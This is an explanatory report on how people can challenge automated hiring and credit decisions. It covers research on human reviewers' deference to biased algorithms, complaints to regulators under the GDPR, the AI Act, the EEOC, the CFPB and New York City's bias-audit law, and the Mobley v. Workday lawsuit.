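In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment on how 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany used algorithmic advice in hiring and lending (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

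The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to do timed sums and to decide how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. They used the results to train models to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models left both out. Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with advice from one of the models, and earned money based on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

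The researchers told participants whether relying on the model they were given could lead them to discriminate, but participants followed the fair and generic models equally often. Without AI, participants tended to favour women. The fair models removed this tendency, and the generic models turned it into discrimination against women. Participants' own preferences about gender and nationality influenced their choices as much with AI as without it.

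These professionals absorbed some of the bias even though they often ignored the model's advice. When the model graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model.

Other studies have found very different rates of deference. *BiasLab* (2026) cites one in which people advised by a racially biased AI picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without advice chose equally across groups. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews a study in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and another in which judges' departures from a sentencing algorithm varied with the defendant's race, age, employment and marital status.

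What matters for appeals is whether reviewers disagree in the right cases, and the evidence on this is discouraging:

- Sele and Chugunova found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026).
- *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked the paperwork in debt cases. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its recommendation corrected it slightly less often than unassisted reviewers got the same cases right.
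- Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs, to test whether better AI makes people less attentive. Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced ones.

Evidence from a real recruitment platform is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a CV database for people to contact. An AI tool suggests 100 candidates for each vacancy, and recruiters can use the list or skip it. The ratio of women's chance of selection to men's, where 1 means parity, was 0.70 for the AI's top suggestions, 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the list, and 0.85 for those who looked at it and then searched for more candidates themselves.

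Recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to how hard the vacancy seemed, so the AI may not have caused the difference between 0.81 and 0.85. The ratio measures the balance between men and women, not whether recruiters found the best candidates. But unlike Owen's recruiter, these recruiters looked beyond the list. The people they contacted from the AI's suggestions had a ratio of 0.79, compared with 0.88 for those they found afterwards.

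Software often outperforms people on ordinary loan applications. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending. Algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting, though the two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. If Ruth's bank let its loan officers overrule the score whenever they liked, it might make more mistakes.

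People seem to improve decisions more when they have information the model lacks. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender whose officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they collected and used "soft" information, which is hard to enter into a model's fields, and less when their own incentives conflicted with the lender's. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a field experiment at an Asian microloan company, where reviewers made better decisions, with less gender bias, when they had both a large amount of information and an explanation of the model's output.

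In most of this research, people make decisions with a recommendation in front of them but don't hear from an applicant who says it is wrong. An appeal gives the reviewer a specific claim to check. Owen's reviewer would only have to check his CV for a forklift licence, which is much easier than judging whether 57th is the right rank. Ruth's reviewer has the harder job of deciding how much a hospital stay should count.

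*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that if a model recommends a loan with low confidence, a biased lender may overrule it, leaving the applicant worse off than if the model had decided alone. Appeals against refusals avoid this danger because the applicant has already been refused, though bias could still affect whose appeals succeed.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people cannot reliably provide any of these forms of oversight, and objects that a right to request a review leaves the work to the person harmed.

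Green also argues that a promise of oversight makes faulty systems look safe enough to use. When Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled against Eric Loomis, it allowed judges to consider risk scores partly because judges could disregard them. Green finds this incoherent because a score that can't change any sentence is useless, and if a score can change sentences, a judge's discretion doesn't make it more accurate.

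Oversight can also shift blame to the people with the least control over the system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service praised the precision of its job-seeker algorithm but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. Owen's employer could likewise advertise its ranking software as objective and blame the recruiter for any mistake.

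These examples show how organisations use oversight to defend themselves, but not how many would have abandoned a faulty system if they couldn't have promised human review, which would be hard to measure. Green's evidence on reviewers is also more mixed than the conclusion. It includes a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

### Training, time and authority

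One reply to Green is that organisations can make reviewers better. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports on another lending field experiment, *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations. Green accepts that some techniques help, such as asking reviewers to make a preliminary decision before they see the software's. But in the research Green cites, training reduced people's tendency to defer to automated systems without eliminating it. That would be a strong objection to using reviewers as the only safeguard, but a weaker one to appeals, since a reviewer who caught only half of the errors would still be better than none.

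Giving reviewers more time may matter as much as training them. At Jobindex, gender balance improved at each stage, from the CVs recruiters saw to the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers attribute this to closer scrutiny, though they did not test it by giving some recruiters more time.

Reviewers need the authority to disagree with their employer as well as with the software. Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals and found that these participants saw themselves as representing their company and did not want to challenge its guidelines. The professionals also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

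Feedback is hard to provide, because a lender rarely learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes that organisations begin by writing down the system's task and its risks. In its hiring example, software scores video interviews, and the risk is that it underrates applicants' suitability. Writing these down partly answers Green's complaint that oversight policies have no clear goal, but an employer can't observe how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

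Green would instead require government agencies to justify an algorithm before using it, including with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then to get public approval. Private employers have no equivalent of public approval, but they could produce the same kind of evidence. For example, an employer could give its reviewers CVs with licences that the parser had missed and count how many the reviewers noticed. It could also check a random sample of its rejections, as the inspector general did with insurers, which might reveal Owen's licence even though he never appealed.

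## Complaints to regulators, and what regulators do with them

Owen's employer has little reason to check its rejections because one applicant asks. A regulator can demand the records of all 360 people whose applications nobody read, but its obligations to the person who complained vary widely.

### A GDPR complaint, from the form to the court

Suppose Ruth lives in Germany, asks her bank why its automated system refused her credit, and gets a paragraph about its general credit policy. Under Article 77 of the GDPR, she can complain to the data protection authority where she lives, where she works or where the breach happened. She doesn't need a lawyer, and she can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for her. The GDPR sets no deadline for complaints, but national law can. In Austria, people must complain within one year of learning of a breach and within three years of the breach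 itself.

The authority must tell Ruth about its progress and the outcome, but it only has to investigate "to the extent appropriate". It can demand documents from the bank and inspect its offices, or it can send the bank one letter and accept the reply.

If the authority finds a breach, it can reprimand the bank, order it to answer Ruth's request, or restrict or ban its use of her data. It can also impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the bank had refused her a human review that Article 22 guarantees, the authority could order one. It can't make the bank lend to her. It also can't award her damages, so she has to sue the bank for those, which she can do at the same time.

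Ruth can also take the authority to court if it rejects her complaint, or if she hears nothing about its progress or outcome within three months. In December 2023, the CJEU held that courts must review such rejections fully, in a case about how long SCHUFA kept records of people's insolvencies. OQ took the authority in Hesse to court after it declined to act on her credit score.

A complainant can't insist on a particular sanction. In a 2024 case, an employee of a savings bank had looked up a customer's data without permission, and the authority took no action against the bank. The CJEU held that an authority that finds a breach doesn't have to impose an order or a fine if neither is necessary to remedy the problem.

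### How often complaints lead to a fine or an order

The privacy organisation noyb calculated from the authorities' statistics that 1.3% of their cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. But an order to explain the refusal would help Ruth more than a fine would.

The European Commission's 2024 report on the GDPR counted corrective measures of every kind, including orders and reprimands. In 2022 the German authorities received about 32,000 complaints and imposed about 3,300 measures, roughly one for every ten complaints. The Dutch authority received about 13,000 complaints and imposed 17 measures, fewer than one for every 700. These ratios don't show how often complaints succeed, because some measures follow investigations that an authority started itself, and some complaints end informally when the company sends the missing answer. Still, a gap this wide suggests that Ruth's chance of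 getting an order depends heavily on where she complains.

The Commission also reported that the median time authorities took to close a complaint ranged from one month to twelve, depending on the country. A dispute over a scoring model can take much longer, as CK's did. Complaints about companies that operate across borders are often slow because several authorities have to cooperate. From April 2027, a new EU regulation will generally give the lead authority 15 months to propose a decision in these cases, plus up to 12 more for especially complex ones.

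### Credit refusals in Hamburg, Berlin and Vienna

In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company over automated credit card refusals. According to *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the authority's interim review of its fines, software had refused several customers with good credit. When they asked for reasons, the company did not give them the information the GDPR requires. The company answered with boilerplate, according to datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

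The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company had cooperated and worked to improve how it answers such requests. The company accepted the fine, which made up almost two thirds of the roughly €775,000 in GDPR fines that Hamburg had imposed that year. Most of the other cases were about things like unwanted advertising and police employees looking people up without a work reason.

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) punished the company for failing to explain its refusals, not for the refusals themselves. Future applicants should get better explanations, but the authority mentions no compensation or new decisions on the applications, so the customers who complained may still have no credit card.

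Berlin's authority had fined a bank €300,000 for a similar failure in May 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision*. Software had refused a credit card to a customer with a high regular income, and the bank answered his questions with general statements about its scoring.

A complaint in Austria challenged the automated decision itself. The energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft had rejected a customer because of an automated assessment by the credit agency KSV1870, and noyb complained on the customer's behalf in August 2024. Nearly 13 months later, the Austrian authority found that KSV1870 had made a prohibited automated decision under Article 22. The authority restricted the processing immediately and ordered both companies to disclose more, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated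 decisions unlawful*. Someone who needs electricity can't wait 13 months, so the ruling may help people the agency would have scored later more than it helps the customer who complained.

### The AI Act and the United Kingdom

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain about a breach of the Act to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The person complaining doesn't have to be the one harmed, so Owen's trade union could complain about the ranking software. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account. Article 85 gives Owen no right to a decision on his case or to go to court if the authority does nothing. He also has little to complain about under the Act yet, since the main duties for high-risk hiring systems don't start until December 2027.

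Since June 2026, UK organisations have had to give people a way to complain directly to them about data protection. They must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days and respond without undue delay. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the person can complain to the ICO.

Ruth would have more leverage over the regulator in Munich than in Manchester, because British courts give the ICO more freedom than the CJEU gives EU authorities. In *Delo* (2023), the Court of Appeal held that the ICO doesn't have to decide the merits of every complaint. If the ICO ignores a complaint for three months, a tribunal can order it to make progress but can't replace the ICO's conclusion with its own.

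### A discrimination charge in the United States

US federal law generally didn't require anyone to explain Owen's rejection, so he can't complain to a federal agency merely because nobody did. He can complain of discrimination to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws against discrimination at work. He must usually file a charge with the EEOC before he can sue under those laws.

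A rejected applicant has 180 days from the rejection to complain, or 300 if a state or local agency enforces a similar law, as in most of the country. For a rejection emailed on 5 February 2026, the longer period ended on 2 December. An applicant who learns a year later that software ranked him will usually be too late.

The EEOC notifies the employer within ten days. It may offer mediation, ask the employer for its account, and demand documents and data, with a subpoena if necessary. If it finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer discriminated, it must first try to negotiate a settlement. If that fails, it can sue the employer or leave that to Owen. In the year to September 2024 the EEOC received 88,531 charges and filed 111 lawsuits, or about one for every 800 charges.

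If the EEOC dismisses Owen's charge or decides not to sue, it sends him a right-to-sue letter, and he then has 90 days to sue. He can generally request the letter 180 days after filing the charge. For an age discrimination claim, he doesn't need the letter and can sue 60 days after filing the charge. He can also ask for the EEOC's file on his case, which may contain the employer's account of how it chose the shortlist.

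A settlement or a lawsuit could get Owen the job, lost pay or damages. That is more than a data protection authority could offer, but he would first have to show discrimination. If the parser missed his forklift licence for reasons unrelated to his race, age or another protected characteristic, the EEOC can't help him.

### The birth date that got an interview

The EEOC's first settlement over automated hiring began with an applicant's experiment. iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC's complaint, a woman over 55 applied with her real birth date and was rejected immediately. She applied again the next day, changing only her birth date to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview.

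The EEOC alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that this had excluded more than 200 qualified applicants. The company denied wrongdoing, but in 2023 it agreed to pay the applicants $365,000, or less than $1,850 each. It also had to adopt new anti-discrimination policies and invite the applicants to reapply.

Stewart attributes the EEOC's success to patterns in the results of many applicants, which nobody could have seen from a single rejection. Those data helped turn one woman's complaint into a case for more than 200 people. But the woman had first run her own experiment, an informal version of the test that Stewart wants every rejected applicant to be able to run.

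*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, notes that the system screened out all older applicants, which made the case unlike a typical disparate-impact claim. Ranking software with no age limit could still place older applicants lower, for example because it favours recent graduates. Those applicants would need to rely on disparate impact unless they could prove that the employer intended this.

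### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2024 several federal agencies, including the EEOC and the CFPB, promised to enforce existing civil rights and consumer laws against automated systems. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) named unrepresentative data and opaque models among the possible causes of discrimination.

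On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact enforcement, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. Franczek's *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025* (2025), a law firm's alert, links the order to the planned closures.

In an internal memo of 15 September, the EEOC told its staff to close by the end of that month all pending charges based solely on disparate impact. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reports that staff had to send the workers right-to-sue letters by 31 October. According to Paretti's *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), the EEOC's leadership can approve limited exceptions. Paretti, a management-side employment lawyer, also thinks it reasonably certain that the agency won't file its own lawsuits on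 this basis.

Disparate impact is still part of the law because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and a president can't repeal a statute by executive order. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) calls civil rights law one of the few existing tools for holding employers accountable for automated hiring. She emphasises that the law requires a screening method to measure what the job needs.

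Workers lost an investigator who could get the selection figures. Suppose Owen is one of 100 Black applicants in a pool of 400, and the software shortlists four of the Black applicants (4%) and 36 of the other 300 (12%). The rate for Black applicants is a third of the rate for everyone else, far below the four-fifths threshold. Owen knows only that he was rejected. The EEOC could have demanded these figures while it investigated his charge. Now he would probably have to sue, persuade a judge to let the case proceed, and then ask for them.

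The EEOC has also given up some of the expertise it would need for such cases. It has removed its 2022 guidance on AI tools and disability discrimination and eliminated the roles of many in-house statisticians and labour economists, according to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), an annual report by the law firm Seyfarth. A future administration could withdraw the memo quickly but would need much longer to rebuild the staff.

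One lawsuit challenges the closures on the ground that workers need disparate impact claims when they lack enough evidence to prove intent, according to the National Law Review.

State agencies can still investigate under their own laws. California's rules on automated employment decisions, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to hiring software and require employers to keep the relevant data for four years. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted rules on disparate impact in employment and lending.

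### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried to make employers publish audit results before anyone complained. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The auditor compares selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool and which qualifications the tool assesses. Each violation can cost between $500 and $1,500 a day.

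Local Law 144 sets no limit on how unequal the audit results may be. An employer could publish an audit in which women's selection rate is 60% of men's and still comply, although the figures might help someone sue under another law.

Under New York City's AI hiring law, candidates can request an alternative process, but *Null Compliance* explains that the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the option to request one as a right to opt out.

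Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide that the law doesn't cover them. Under the city's rules, it applies only if the employer:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including human judgment

Two employers could use identical software and have different obligations because they describe their procedures differently. If Owen's employer said its recruiter makes the decisions, Owen would have no documents to disprove it.

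For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and looked for the required documents from 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The study does not treat a missing document as proof that an employer broke the law, because some employers may not have used an automated hiring tool, and others may have decided that theirs was exempt or notified candidates by email. It calls this uncertainty "null compliance."

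Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above the four-fifths threshold. The tools may be that fair, but employers with worse results also have a reason not to publish them. According to the study, the maximum penalty for one violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Public audits remained rare. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the reports they could find by early November 2024, for a total of 44.

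### The audit of New York's enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 and initially relied on complaints. Its commissioner at the time told the city council in June 2025 that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. In Mayuga (2025), *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, she also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to acquire that expertise. The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers complied, because applicants who don't know about a tool can't complain about it.

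Even people who knew what to complain about could struggle to reach the department. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the system "ineffective" after examining the department's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper, three quarters of the test calls that auditors made to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools never reached the department.

The department had also reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train staff, and ask employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

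Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine has emphasised enforcing existing laws as part of the city's AI strategy.

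No penalty under Local Law 144 appears to have become public. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) includes no new rules for the law, though it includes planned rules on the wrongful deactivation of ride-hailing drivers and delivery workers. The city council ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees in *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026).

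### A complaint to the CFPB

In the US, Ruth can complain about her bank to the CFPB online or by phone. The bureau forwards the complaint to the bank, which should generally respond within 15 days, or within 60 if it tells her it needs more time. If she complains on 6 April, she should have a final answer by 5 June. She can then send feedback on the bank's response. The bureau publishes the complaint without her name, and includes her account of what happened only if she agrees.

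The CFPB doesn't decide who is right. If the bank repeats that Ruth's card balances are too high, the bank can close the complaint "with explanation", and the bureau won't normally order it to review the application again. A complaint can still work, since it may reach someone at the bank with more authority than the person who answered Ruth's first call. This second person might notice the missing card limit and reopen the application.

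The CFPB may send a complaint to another agency if it doesn't handle complaints about that company. Ruth can also complain directly to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which her refusal letter named as the bank's supervisor. The office can check whether the bank followed the law, but it can't settle a private dispute over whether she deserved the loan.

The CFPB also uses complaints to decide which companies to examine or investigate. A single complaint about a missing credit limit is unlikely to attract its attention, but 500 complaints about the same card company might. However, the bureau has been less willing to act since early 2025, and it has also moved to take disparate impact out of Regulation B.

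### Massachusetts and the student lender

States can bring cases that federal agencies won't. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. Earnest had used AI underwriting models since 2014 in a three-stage process that included "knockout rules", according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). These rules automatically reject an applicant for a single characteristic, regardless of the rest of the application.

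One of Earnest's models used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. Two graduates with the same income, debts and payment record could therefore get different results because of how other students at their colleges had repaid. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Its other allegations, set out in the Massachusetts Attorney General’s Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), were that Earnest:

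- did not test its models for disparate impact
- trained them on arbitrary human decisions
- automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status
- sent inaccurate adverse action notices

The last allegation matters for anyone who relies on the stated reasons to detect discrimination. If a notice lists the wrong factors, an applicant can read it carefully and never suspect that her college counted against her. Even an accurate notice would not have shown her how the model treated Black and white applicants as groups. An investigator with access to the model and the applications can find out which factors counted and how the model treated each group.

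Earnest agreed to stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, adopt written policies on AI, and report regularly to the attorney general. The parties filed the settlement in court, but no judge decided whether the allegations were true. The $2.5 million went to the state, and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office does not mention any payments to rejected applicants or a new review of their applications.

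### Who benefits from public enforcement

| Case | What the company had to do or did | Who received money |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg credit cards | Worked to improve its answers to customers | The state, €492,000 |
| iTutorGroup | Change its policies and invite rejected applicants to reapply | Rejected applicants, $365,000 |
| Earnest | Drop two rules, adopt AI policies and report to the state | The state, $2.5 million |

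Regulators can change a system for people who will never complain. If one borrower had sued Earnest and won damages, the lender could have paid her and kept the college default rate in its model, but the settlement removed it for everyone. Regulators can also obtain data on thousands of applicants without first proving a case, which is especially useful against discrimination that no individual can see.

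They are much less reliable at correcting one person's refusal. Of these three companies, only iTutorGroup had to pay the people it rejected, and those people were invited to reapply, not offered jobs. A regulator with limited staff has good reason to choose a case that affects thousands of people over Ruth's missing card limit, even if her evidence is stronger. Applicants in Colorado will have new rights from January, but only the attorney general can enforce them, so applicants will depend on which cases the attorney general chooses.

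A change of government can also end a sound investigation, as happened to workers who had filed disparate-impact charges. The GDPR gives people somewhat better protection, because they can ask a court to review an authority's decision or its failure to respond. In the US, the main protection is the right to sue the employer or lender directly. A complaint to the CFPB doesn't extend the deadline for a lawsuit, so Ruth shouldn't wait too long for a regulator before suing.

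## Lawsuits over automated hiring

An applicant can sue without waiting for a regulator to act, but she has to gather the evidence herself. In US hiring cases, she usually claims disparate impact, because few applicants can show that anyone meant the software to discriminate.

### What an applicant has to prove

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act is the main federal law against race and sex discrimination at work. A disparate-impact case under it can have four steps:

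1. The applicant identifies the practice that caused the harm, such as a ranking tool. If nobody can separate the parts of a selection process, she can challenge the whole process.
2. She shows that the practice caused a significant disparity between groups.
3. The employer has to justify the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
4. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

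Age claims fall under a different statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which is easier on employers. The employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the fourth step does not apply. Suppose software gives extra points for recent training, which older applicants tend to lack. The employer might win by showing that this preference is reasonable, even if a skills test would have worked as well and excluded fewer older people.

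Suppose a company receives 400 applications, half of them from people aged 40 or over. Its software advances 60 of the 200 older applicants (30%) and 100 of the 200 younger ones (50%). Dividing 30% by 50% gives 0.6, well below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule don't cover age, but the ratio is a useful first check.

Courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap. If age made no difference, a gap this large would arise less than once in 10,000 times. If the software had advanced 3 of 10 older applicants and 5 of 10 younger ones, the ratio would also be 0.6, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about two times in three.

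The employer may answer that the two groups had different qualifications. Suppose the job requires a certificate that 80 of the older applicants and 20 of the younger ones lack. Among those who have it, the software advanced 60 of 120 older people (50%) and 100 of 180 younger ones (56%), so the ratio of the two rates rises to 0.9. The applicant would then have to challenge the certificate requirement instead of the software.

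The federal government now disputes part of this law. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), the Justice Department argued in a 9 June memo that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines conflict with Title VII. In September, 14 state attorneys general replied that the disparate-impact doctrine remains valid. The memo doesn't bind courts, so applicants can still use the four steps.

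### Getting the figures

An applicant needs the ages and results of all 400 people to calculate the 0.6, but he knows only his own. The employer and its software vendor hold the other records, and federal law doesn't require them to publish them. New York City's public audits compare applicants by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age. A second application with a false birth date can expose a fixed age limit, as it did at iTutorGroup, but it reveals much less about software that tends to rank older people lower.

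The applicant therefore usually has to sue before he can see the data, and the defendant will ask the judge to dismiss the case. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls such a motion a legal "So what?" because the defendant argues that the applicant would have no claim even if everything in the complaint were true. If the judge refuses, no facts have been settled yet, and the case moves on to discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other.

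### Why Derek Mobley sued the software company

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's recruitment software, and that all of them rejected him. On 21 February 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers.

A judge dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024, finding that his own experience did not show a broad disparity and that he had not made clear whose use of the tools he was challenging, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024). Mobley filed again with more detail. He had applied for a job at the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Hewlett Packard had turned him down for a job whose requirements, he said, matched the work he was already doing there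 as a contractor.

This time Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley's disparate-impact claims based on race, age and disability proceed. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she reasoned that a single rejection can't establish a disparity, but that Mobley had more than 100 from employers in many industries, and Workday was common to all of them. She also relied on his allegations about biased training data and personality tests.

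How much 100 rejections prove depends on how selective the jobs were. If Mobley had an independent 10% chance of passing each screening, the chance of failing all 100 would be about 1 in 38,000. If he had a 2% chance, it would be about 1 in 8. The number of rejections also doesn't show why he was rejected, since any weakness that appears in every application would produce the same pattern. At this stage, though, Mobley only needed a plausible claim.

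### When a vendor counts as an employer

The federal laws Mobley relies on forbid employers to discriminate, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants. According to Mobley, Workday's software performs that function by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

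Lin contrasted this with an employer that sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40. The company that makes the spreadsheet program isn't the employer's agent, because its software plays no part in deciding whom to hire. By this reasoning, the vendor that ranked Owen 57th could be liable, but a vendor whose software only screened applicants using the employer's own yes-or-no question about a forklift licence probably could not.

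Workday argued that the word "agent" makes employers liable for their agents' actions but doesn't make the agents liable. It cited an appeals court decision that individual supervisors can't be sued under these laws. Lin replied that supervisors have limited resources and are closely controlled by their employers, and that neither was true of Workday.

She also put a hypothetical case to Workday's lawyer, in which a vendor secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer agreed that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this. Without agent liability, it seemed, nobody would be liable. This argument is strong for intentional discrimination but weaker for disparate impact, where the employer is responsible for the effects of its tools even if it didn't know about them. But an employer that can't inspect an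 algorithm can do little to fix it, which is still a good reason to hold the vendor responsible.

Lin rejected two of Mobley's other theories. Lin ruled that Workday wasn't an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. Lin also ruled that Mobley hadn't alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. The EEOC had supported Mobley at this stage, citing guidance that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

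### From one applicant to thousands

On 16 May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants could choose to join. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 but were not recommended by its AI.

Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone, so the collective had no members. Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An applicant rated "low" could count as one the AI did not recommend. She told the two sides to work out how to separate applicants who were recommended from those who were not.

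The standard at this stage is low. Mobley had to make substantial allegations that a single policy affected everyone in the group. Meeting that standard meant only that the court would notify people who might want to join. After discovery, Workday can ask Lin to break up the collective.

Workday's most serious objection was that employers use its software in different ways. Applicants need to combine data from many employers because one employer's numbers are often too small. If 20 employers each advance 3 of 10 older applicants and 5 of 10 younger ones, none of their figures proves much alone, but together they make 60 of 200 against 100 of 200. However, the same totals can arise without any disparity at all:

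| Advanced by | Aged 40 or over | Under 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 30 of 50 (60%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| Employer B | 30 of 150 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Both together | 60 of 200 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

Both invented employers treat the two age groups equally, but most of the older people applied to the more selective one. Mobley's experts would therefore have to compare applicants within each employer before combining the results. Lin held that differences between employers don't rule out a collective case if statistics can show the overall effect of one policy. Workday can still present evidence that its AI doesn't work as one policy.

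Workday also told the court that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected on its software during the period, so the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that this estimate ignored the limits on who could join, and that widespread alleged discrimination is no reason to leave people uninformed. In July 2025 she added applicants whom HiredScore's AI features had assessed to the collective, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday had bought HiredScore in 2024.

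People had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*. Many would not have known which employers used Workday. The plaintiffs wanted applicants to pick from a list of Workday's customers, but Workday said that publishing the list would harm those customers and its own competitive position. Lin let Workday give the list to an administrator instead, HR Dive reports.

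By April the Workday case had thousands of plaintiffs, according to *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026). If 100 million people had been eligible to join, even 10,000 plaintiffs would be 0.01% of them.

### Who has the data

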